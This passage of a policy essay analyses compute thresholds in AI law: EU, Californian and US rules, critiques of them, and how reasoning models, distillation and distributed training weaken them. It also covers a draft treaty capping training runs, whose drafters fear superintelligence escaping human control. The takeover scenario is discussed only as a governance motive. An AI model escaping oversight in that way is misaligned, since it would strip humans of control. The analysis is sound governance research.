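| S. 2938 | 10^26 | None | Introduced in September 2025 |
| House discussion draft | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million; heavier duties above $500 million | Draft of June 2026 |

A separate executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the federal government early access to leading models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is unclear whether training compute affects which models it covers.

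### The case for starting with compute

Heim and Koessler base their defence of compute thresholds on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes. As training compute rises, a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. In an early version, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, the relationship was roughly:

error ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

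Ten times as much compute therefore reduced the error by about 11%. Even a modest reduction can matter, because lower error tends to go with new abilities, and malicious users could do harm with some abilities, such as writing software that breaks into computers. A more capable model also tends to attract more users, who rely on it more heavily, so its failures do more damage.

Compute predicts a model's error well and its abilities less well. Abilities predict harm even less well, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept this but argue that better measures of risk become available too late to serve as a first test. A developer can estimate compute before training, but cannot test a model's abilities until it is trained or count its users until it is released. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also confirm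 the amount of compute without seeing the developer's code or data.

Compute also costs money, so a threshold exempts small developers without having to define "small". A university group fine-tuning a modest model can tell without legal advice that it has used far less than 10^26 operations. Officials can then require slower and more expensive tests for models above the threshold. Heim and Koessler would allow safeguards that apply automatically to these models, provided that a developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

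A fixed compute threshold singles out the leading developers for only a limited time. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the compute used in leading training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months, and the developers behind the leaders soon cross the threshold too.

It is less clear whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But regulators would have reason to raise it if models just above it turn out to be fairly harmless, or if many small companies can afford to train models that exceed it. Heim and Koessler think either change could be right. France and Germany argue for a higher European threshold because of the burden on companies, but say little about whether the models it would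 release from scrutiny are safe.

### Hooker's criticism

The best-known criticism of these laws is Sara Hooker's 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued that thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Researchers have also been bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so a regulator who picks 10^26 operations has no good grounds for expecting any particular ability to appear at that scale.

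Hooker pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024 with 8 billion parameters and which beat Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the parameter counts suggest, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion. By the formula for training compute, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon 180B's 4 × 10^24, though it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. A fivefold difference within a year is still enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable, and more efficient training and reasoning models have since further weakened the link between training compute and capability.

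Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds. Officials use them to decide which models to examine, much as a tax authority might audit everyone above a certain income without assuming that they have all cheated.

The reply that a compute threshold is only a first filter works against the objection that thresholds catch harmless models, since those mistakes do little harm. It works less well when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because later scrutiny applies only to the models the filter catches. The EU's power to designate smaller models reduces this problem, provided that officials hear about them. The American laws give officials no such power over individual models, so correcting a miss means changing the definition, which in California requires passing another bill.

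A compute threshold gives officials some warning of a dangerous ability if the largest models develop it first, even though smaller models later reach it without being covered. It gives no warning if a specialised model below the threshold gets there first. This is most plausible in biology, which explains why Biden's order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. SB 53 and the House draft have no such lower threshold.

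### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often have to use proxies but think the compute threshold is a badly chosen one. They would regulate large AI companies rather than large models. The law might cover, for example, any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their products are risky and change too quickly for officials to write rules for each one.

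Their first reason is that counting training compute is getting harder. If a run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the lost work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, its ordinary use might count as training. A developer might use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then build a new model that falls below the threshold. States may also answer these questions differently. The European guidelines settle some of these points, but only with a long annex.

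Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. Staff might sabotage safety systems or leak valuable research, and a company might use an unreleased model internally. A law that applies to the company can cover all of these risks.

Such a law is also more neutral between development paths. A company that moves its budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or from training to inference compute, still spends the money and so remains covered. It could escape only by spending less, and then it could no longer compete with the leading companies.

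Spending, however, is an even cruder proxy for danger than compute. A large company may spend billions on harmless recommendation systems, while a small one may copy a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this, since they mean their proposal for the five to ten American companies at the front of the field and don't offer it as a complete system of AI regulation.

California and the House draft move partway towards this idea by adding revenue tests, but the heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and compute tests. They do not apply to a giant company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations, or to a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales, even if it trains the largest model in the world. Under the House draft, that start-up would not even have to publish a report on its model. A test based on spending, as Ball and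 Ramakrishnan suggest, would cover it.

### Filter or deterrent?

Whether these laws discourage large training runs depends on the cost of compliance relative to the cost of the run. The rental price of chips is the best measure of a single run's cost, since a developer that buys chips can reuse them. At full speed, H100s would need 2.8 million chip-hours to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but in practice they achieve perhaps 40% of that speed. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the final run costs about $17 million at the European threshold and $170 million at the American one, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

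A company that employed 20 specialists to do the required testing and paperwork, at $500,000 each per year including overheads, would spend $10 million a year. The House draft would also let the government charge fees to cover its costs. If the government recovered its whole authorised budget of $100 million a year equally from ten developers, each would pay another $10 million a year.

| | Cost of the final run | Assumed yearly cost of compliance | Compliance as a share of the run |
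|---|---|---|---|
| European threshold, 10^25 FLOP | $17 million | $10 million | About 60% |
| American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, with fees | $170 million | $20 million | About 12% |

The staffing figure is a guess, and both shares overstate the burden for an established developer, which already tests its models, spreads the cost over several of them and spends far more on research than on any final run. The heavier duties in California and the House draft fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which $20 million is less than 4% of sales. The American thresholds therefore determine which of these companies' models are regulated but do little to deter large training runs. The European threshold could discourage a small company with a single model just above 10^25 FLOP, which is probably why France and Germany want to raise it.

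Even there, the pressure is strong only for runs planned just above the threshold. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can avoid the European presumption by cutting its compute by about 10%. By the early scaling law, this raises the model's error by only about half a percent, so the company might well make the cut. A company planning 10^26 FLOP would have to cut more than nine-tenths of its compute, and would almost certainly prefer to comply. It could also train the model and keep it off the European market, since the Act applies only to models that reach the EU.

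Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may keep models just below a threshold, but they give no example of one that did. Tens of models are expected to cross the European threshold in 2026, which suggests that it has not held many companies back, though those companies might have trained even more large models without the law. A better test would be to look for an unusual cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP, as economists look for clusters of taxpayers who report incomes just below a higher tax band. But developers often keep their compute figures secret, and the 30% margin for error could hide a small cluster even from the Commission.

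## Reasoning models and the weakening link between training size and ability

A developer can stay below a compute threshold without accepting a weaker model if it has another way to add ability. One way is to build a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 scored about as well as o1 in published tests but was trained with less than half the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek also described its method in unusual detail, which makes R1 a good test of whether training compute still tracks ability.

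### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3, a language model that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding. According to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program rewards each answer for being correct and for following a set layout. Training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

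advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Leaving layout aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn one point each. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives a correct answer an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to produce reasoning like that in the correct answers, without anyone having to show it how to solve the problem.

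An early version, R1-Zero, had no other training after pretraining. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common result from several attempts. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek gave R1 further training to make its reasoning readable and to improve the model outside mathematics and coding.

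This method needs a capable model to start from. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, each one's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, from the research institute Epoch AI, notes that reinforcement learning works much better on a model that already performs well. A developer therefore still needs a large pretraining run or somebody else's pretrained model.

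### R1 against larger models

V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The formula for training compute therefore gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning had added at least 6 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of about 4 × 10^24.

That estimate now looks too high. Epoch AI guessed that the model wrote 65,536 answers for each training step, but DeepSeek later gave the number as 512. Assuming the same average answer length, the main stage of reinforcement learning took less than 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.2% of pretraining. Its share of chip time was larger, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time. *DeepSeek R1*, a summary of the company's reports, puts all post-training at 147,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.7 million for pretraining. A rule that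 counts FLOP therefore gives almost no weight to the reinforcement learning that raised R1-Zero's mathematics score fivefold.

DeepSeek published scores for R1 and o1 on 11 tests, and o1 scored higher on six. Developers tend to publish results that favour their own models, so Epoch AI suspects that o1 was slightly better overall. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute, but SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which Epoch AI roughly estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the claim and the estimate are both right, R1 nearly matched a model that took more than ten times as much training compute.

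Reasoning accounts for only part of that saving. V3 had already beaten Meta's Llama 3 70B with about half the compute, mainly because of a better design.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Training it took an estimated 5 × 10^24 FLOP, again about half the European threshold. OpenAI reported that it performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of the company's own reasoning models. This is weaker evidence than R1's results, because Epoch AI thinks o4-mini was itself probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

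### More computation at use

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long answer, and the user then pays for the length. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this inference compute with pretraining. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective size = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

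Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train and its user spends 10,000 times the normal computation on a question. The formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The research behind the formula puts the multiplier, here 0.7, between 0.5 and 1, so the equivalent training size could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

Many methods reach a plateau beyond which extra inference does not improve results. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's generation could make good use of 100,000 times the normal computation, though OpenAI has shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much as o1-mini. The gains are greatest for tasks that have checkable answers and take people a long time, as much of mathematics and programming does. Searching software for weaknesses also has both features, so the unevenness of the gains is not reassuring.

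R1 cost $2.20 per million tokens of output at its launch, so an answer of 1,000 tokens cost about a fifth of a cent. Generating 10,000 times as much output for one question would cost $22. A criminal looking for a flaw in a bank's software could easily pay that, but a company answering a billion questions a day could not pay it for each one. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times more computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Extra inference is therefore most worrying where a few very good answers could do great harm.

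*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules and finds that all of them base duties on training compute and none bases any on inference.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that post-training alone produced 18 months of gains. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, yet outperformed it at tasks such as coding and search. It estimates that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a company that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

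The same article predicted that this would not last. Developers could expand post-training with little extra compute because it started so small, but they were expanding it so fast that it would soon take up much of the training compute budget. They would then have to increase total training compute again.

The estimates for 2026 fit that prediction, although they are rough. Grok 4 is the largest run that Epoch AI has estimated, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has speculated that Anthropic used about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimated about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP from the chips that Anthropic probably had, assuming 200,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% of their full speed for low-precision arithmetic.

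Few developers reveal how much of a model's training compute goes to reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes coding tools, said that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Cursor is a small specialist company and may not be typical of leading developers, but the proportion is far higher than R1's 0.2%. Counting pretraining alone, as Heim and Koessler propose, would miss more than half of the compute used to train such a model.

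More is known about how companies divide their compute between development and use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other. Anthropic spent more on research and training than on inference that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Most research compute goes to experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models used about 10% of the company's research and development compute in 2024. If that share held in 2025, the final training runs that thresholds count made up roughly 5% of all the compute OpenAI used that year.

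### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for any given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ r^t

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year (r = 3), an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in about 2.1 years. A threshold meant to cover the same ability must therefore fall at the same rate. The EU chose a threshold of 10^25 in 2023, so the equivalent three years later would be about 4 × 10^23. The equivalent of the American threshold of 10^26, set the same year, would be about 4 × 10^24, close to the compute used to train R1.

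The threefold rate is far from certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives it from what users pay to reach a given test score, after removing the effects of cheaper chips and of competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest of these estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

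| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^25 FLOP to shrink to 10^24 | Equivalent of 10^25 after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The estimates differ so much partly because developers seldom publish training compute, which leaves researchers fitting trends to a handful of models. They also measure different things. MIRI's figure measures how fast followers catch up, by any means including copying, with an ability that someone else has already reached. That is closer to what a regulator needs to know than the rate at which researchers invent better algorithms, though it is also based on little data.

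Some of the measured progress may be out of reach for developers that train only small models. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements work the same way, a developer that stays below a threshold gains less from them than the average, and the threshold stays effective for longer. But these experiments were tiny, and applying their results to modern models means extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude.

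Even knowing the rate exactly would not settle whether to raise or lower the threshold, a question that Heim and Koessler left open. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold meant to catch only the leading models would therefore have to rise fivefold a year, taking the EU's figure from 10^25 to more than 10^27 in three years. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall to 4 × 10^23 in the same period. Because these figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, a regulator must first decide whether the law is meant to cover the leading models or the dangerous ones.

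If the training-compute threshold stays fixed, it will gradually work less well, covering more and more models while missing equally capable ones that fall below it. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Copying a stronger model

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of the larger "teacher" model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. DeepSeek used R1 to produce several smaller reasoning models, which beat the standard versions of the same models.

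Training the student model can take very little compute. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, to train the final version of R1, and Epoch AI estimates that they total 6.4 billion tokens. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on two passes through a dataset of that size would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips could perform in less than a week. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI might want to keep its models' reasoning secret because this kind of training takes so little compute.

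The European guidelines do not count the teacher's compute, so distillation is a lawful way to build a strong model below the threshold. But it mostly spreads existing abilities, because somebody must first train the teacher and the student does not usually surpass it. Distillation is therefore a bigger problem for a national rule than for a worldwide one, since developers could distil a large model trained abroad.

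Reasoning models complicate this, because a developer can also use them to improve their successors. Ord describes a cycle in which a model spends extra inference on hard problems, its developer trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and the process repeats with the improved model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way, but the winner of a Go game can be determined from the rules. Nobody knows how well the cycle works where answers are harder to check. The European guidelines would at least count the computation used to generate the training data, if the developer reports it.

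### Spreading a run over many sites

Splitting a training run between several data centres does not reduce its total compute, so the developer's legal duties stay the same, but the authorities may find the run harder to detect. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of "know your customer" rules, which make data centres identify anyone who rents enough chips for a very large run. California's SB 1047 contained such a rule. A developer that rents a quarter of the chips from each of four companies could stay below the limit at every one.

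Splitting a training run across sites is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the parameters, and distance delays every exchange. Epoch AI calculates that even inside DeepSeek's single cluster of 2,048 chips, a simple approach could have spent longer moving data than the 55 days the whole run took. Large companies have nevertheless made progress. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. OpenAI did so because no single cluster was big enough, and its clusters were still industrial sites that an inspector could find. Training across thousands of scattered computers would be much harder to detect, but Hyperdimensional considers it unlikely.

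### Did regulation cause the change?

There is little sign that compute thresholds gave AI developers the kind of legal reason to switch methods that Burk's seed producers had. OpenAI released o1 in the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and almost a year before the EU's duties began. Commercial reasons are enough to explain the move. Developers were reportedly getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs, possibly because good text was running short, and reinforcement learning offered more improvement per dollar. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI was under pressure from rivals whose models were better at coding.

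American export controls are a more plausible cause. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the slower connections, for example by moving data while the chips were still calculating. They would have had less reason to do this with better hardware.

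The controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek would have been less efficient without them. Every AI company saves money by using less compute, and American companies with access to the best chips have also improved quickly. In early 2025 Epoch AI guessed DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. A chip shortage can also slow progress, because developers find better methods by running experiments.

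### Proposed repairs

Regulators could count more of the computation toward their thresholds. The EU already counts reinforcement learning, which will matter more as its share of the computation grows. Inference after release is harder to count because the amount depends on the customer, and a developer that publishes its model for download cannot know how long others will run it. Ord explains that including inference would also require regulators to identify dangerous uses of models, rather than dangerous models as they do under existing thresholds.

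Ord suggests using two thresholds instead. The law would cover any model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model trained to benefit from long reasoning whose pretraining exceeded a lower threshold, such as 10^24. This would cover both R1 and gpt-oss-120b. It would miss a reasoning model built on Llama 3 8B, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain, and the lower threshold would become outdated as quickly as any other. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training for long reasoning, since most leading models now have some.

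Regulators could also test abilities directly. After R1 appeared, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the EU should adjust its threshold over time and supplement it with measures of capability. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general-purpose AI model providers* reports that the Commission's guidelines also describe training compute as an imperfect proxy.

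Reasoning models make capability tests harder to interpret, because the result depends on how much inference the evaluator pays for. A model that fails at $1 per question may succeed at $1,000. *The Price of Progress* recommends that evaluators publish what each test cost, and finds that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. A dangerous ability that costs $1,000 to use this year might therefore cost $100 to $200 next year, so regulators should test with a budget well above what ordinary users spend today.

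Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers avoids most of these counting problems. It would also cover the experiments that make up most of a leading laboratory's research compute. But it works less well for companies that follow the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the chip time for R1's final training cost about $6 million, and says a competitor that learns what worked for the leaders can repeat it for a fraction of the original cost. A spending threshold low enough to cover such a company would also cover many harmless ones.

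Caputo would have governments monitor several inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms, and require more openness from developers. That would give officials earlier warning that the methods were changing, but it would take far more staff and expertise than checking a single number. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further by restricting research into more efficient training.

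### What the largest developers still get from compute

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the best models still come from companies with very large amounts of compute. In September 2026, the top three models on Epoch AI's capabilities index came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic had about 1.2 million. Efficient methods do not remove this advantage, because a company with more chips can use the same methods on a larger scale.

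The size of a single training run has become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that most of the best models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, while some much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had not clearly beaten their rivals. On Epoch's index, the leading models have improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A company's total compute is now a better guide to its position than the FLOP count of any one model, which favours regulating developers rather than individual models.

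The leading developers' advantage is also short-lived. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. That lag may be enough for a reporting rule, because officials can examine a dangerous ability in the largest models and have about half a year to prepare before others can download a model that has it. A compute cap has to prevent the ability from appearing at all, so regulators must lower the cap as fast as developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute.

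## A draft treaty that would cap training runs

Neither European nor American law stops a company from training as large a model as it can afford. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, possibly for decades. The drafters fear that superintelligence would escape human control and wipe out humanity. The cap is about a third of the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3, and roughly a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

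The drafters accept that governments are not ready to sign the treaty, but it is still the most detailed plan for preventing large-scale training. It also shows how much else governments would have to control to enforce that limit.

### From a pause letter to a treaty text

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on. The letter based its limit on how powerful a system would be, which a developer cannot be sure of before training it.

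*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that governments ban models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and require safeguards, such as outside audits, for those above 10^21. Governments would meet at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. The ban covered possession and use as well as training, so it would have outlawed some models that people already relied on. Miotti left most of the enforcement to an agency that governments had yet to negotiate.

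*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals that would start regulating at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Researchers who want a treaty mostly agree on compute as the measure, but their thresholds differ by up to a factor of 10,000.

### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues kept Miotti's cap of 10^24 FLOP but would let people go on using existing models. Their limits are:

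| Type of training | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| New model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New model | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Post-training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A developer planning a run in the monitored range would hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the data centre, check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and sign their approval. Either country's inspectors could refuse, even if the developer was in a third country such as Brazil. The treaty's technical agency could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

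The drafters call these figures best guesses. They chose 10^22 because hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. They put the cap slightly below the leading open models of 2025 to leave some room for better algorithms.

The limit on post-training addresses models that have already been released. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they might stop people from making large improvements to them.

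This looks like the weakest of the limits. Training an existing 30-billion-parameter model on R1's worked solutions takes only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so under the draft a developer could do it without approval. The restrictions on research might stop a developer from inventing a new method, but reusing DeepSeek's published method is not obviously research.

### Finding and watching the chips

To enforce the cap, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into a site declared to the technical agency. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

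The limit of 16 follows from the cap. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, which is too slow to be of much use to a cheat. Larger hidden clusters would break the cap sooner but are easier to find:

| H100s in a hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chance of finding the site, according to the drafters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy to find |
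| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Starting to become difficult |

Sites with a few hundred to a few thousand chips are hard to police because they might escape notice and can break the cap within weeks. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Investigators would look for hidden chips by checking sales records and electricity use and by interviewing technicians, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

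New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors that go into AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing, since owners would be allowed to run existing models on them but not to train large new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so one way to enforce this is to connect the chips with slow cables. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate periodic inspections as ready for use but say that monitoring devices built into the chips have no working prototypes. Until such devices are available, inspectors would have to be on site all the time, as they are at American nuclear power plants. If constant inspection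 still gave too little assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### Closing the substitutes

A cap on its own would push developers towards better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model trained at the cap would match Grok 4 in under six years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, a rate MIRI has suggested, that would take about 18 months. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites, and it lets governments extend these restrictions to research on entirely different approaches to AI.

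Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments would interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

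The draft treaty starts with a limit on large training runs but ends up covering most other development paths too. European crop law left breeders free to use radiation instead of genetic engineering. This agreement is meant to block the substitutes as well, which requires a far more intrusive system. Developers could still get more out of permitted models without retraining them, for example by writing better prompts, though the technical agency would watch for sudden gains.

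They could also build narrow systems. The agency could approve exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP. Research on a particular application would stay legal if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

That test is easy to apply to a system that only steers a car, but much harder to apply to a drug-discovery system that reads scientific papers, writes software and plans experiments. The agency's director would decide such cases, and the United States or China could overrule the decision. The exceptions bring the rule closer to what the drafters fear, which is general systems and not large calculations as such. But they also bring back the arguments over categories that a simple numerical limit was supposed to avoid.

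### Why limit size?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They limit compute instead because, as Heim and Koessler argued, it is known before training, unlike a model's abilities.

The treaty's drafters think it would be too late to wait and test the finished model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, so once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

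Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would therefore use tests to adjust the cap, not to replace it. When a model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute, officials would lower the cap. This is a reasonable way to keep the cap current, though officials would learn that it was too high only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

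The argument makes a good case for using compute if governments must act before training starts, but it does not show that they need a fixed ban. Governments could instead let developers increase compute in small steps and test each model before allowing the next. Scher and colleagues answer that the dangerous level is unknown, so any step might cross it. The strength of this objection depends on whether abilities arrive gradually or in jumps, which researchers have been poor at predicting. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a middle course, in which developers above a threshold would undergo audits and a network of government safety institutes could halt their work if the risk was unacceptable.

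The argument also doesn't establish how high the cap should be. Dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP were in use by 2025 without causing a catastrophe, so the cap would certainly apply to some harmless models. The drafters accept this in exchange for a safety margin.

### Rivals outside the agreement

A country that stops may lose its lead to one that does not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that the ban has to be global, with the United States and China in charge and other countries joining partly to keep their access to AI chips.

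The drafters' main reply to the fear of cheating is that no country would gain from racing to build superintelligence, because it would kill whoever built it first. This will persuade only governments that share the drafters' view of superintelligence. A government that expects to control it and gain a decisive military advantage from it has a strong reason to cheat.

The draft relies on threats against such governments. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders and could impose sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb data centres, and other members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues compare such attacks to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous, and a country that had promised not to retaliate might do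 so anyway.

The choice of proxy matters more when enforcement can include force. The draft treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It requires any military action to be proportionate, but a government could still face sanctions over a large but harmless model.

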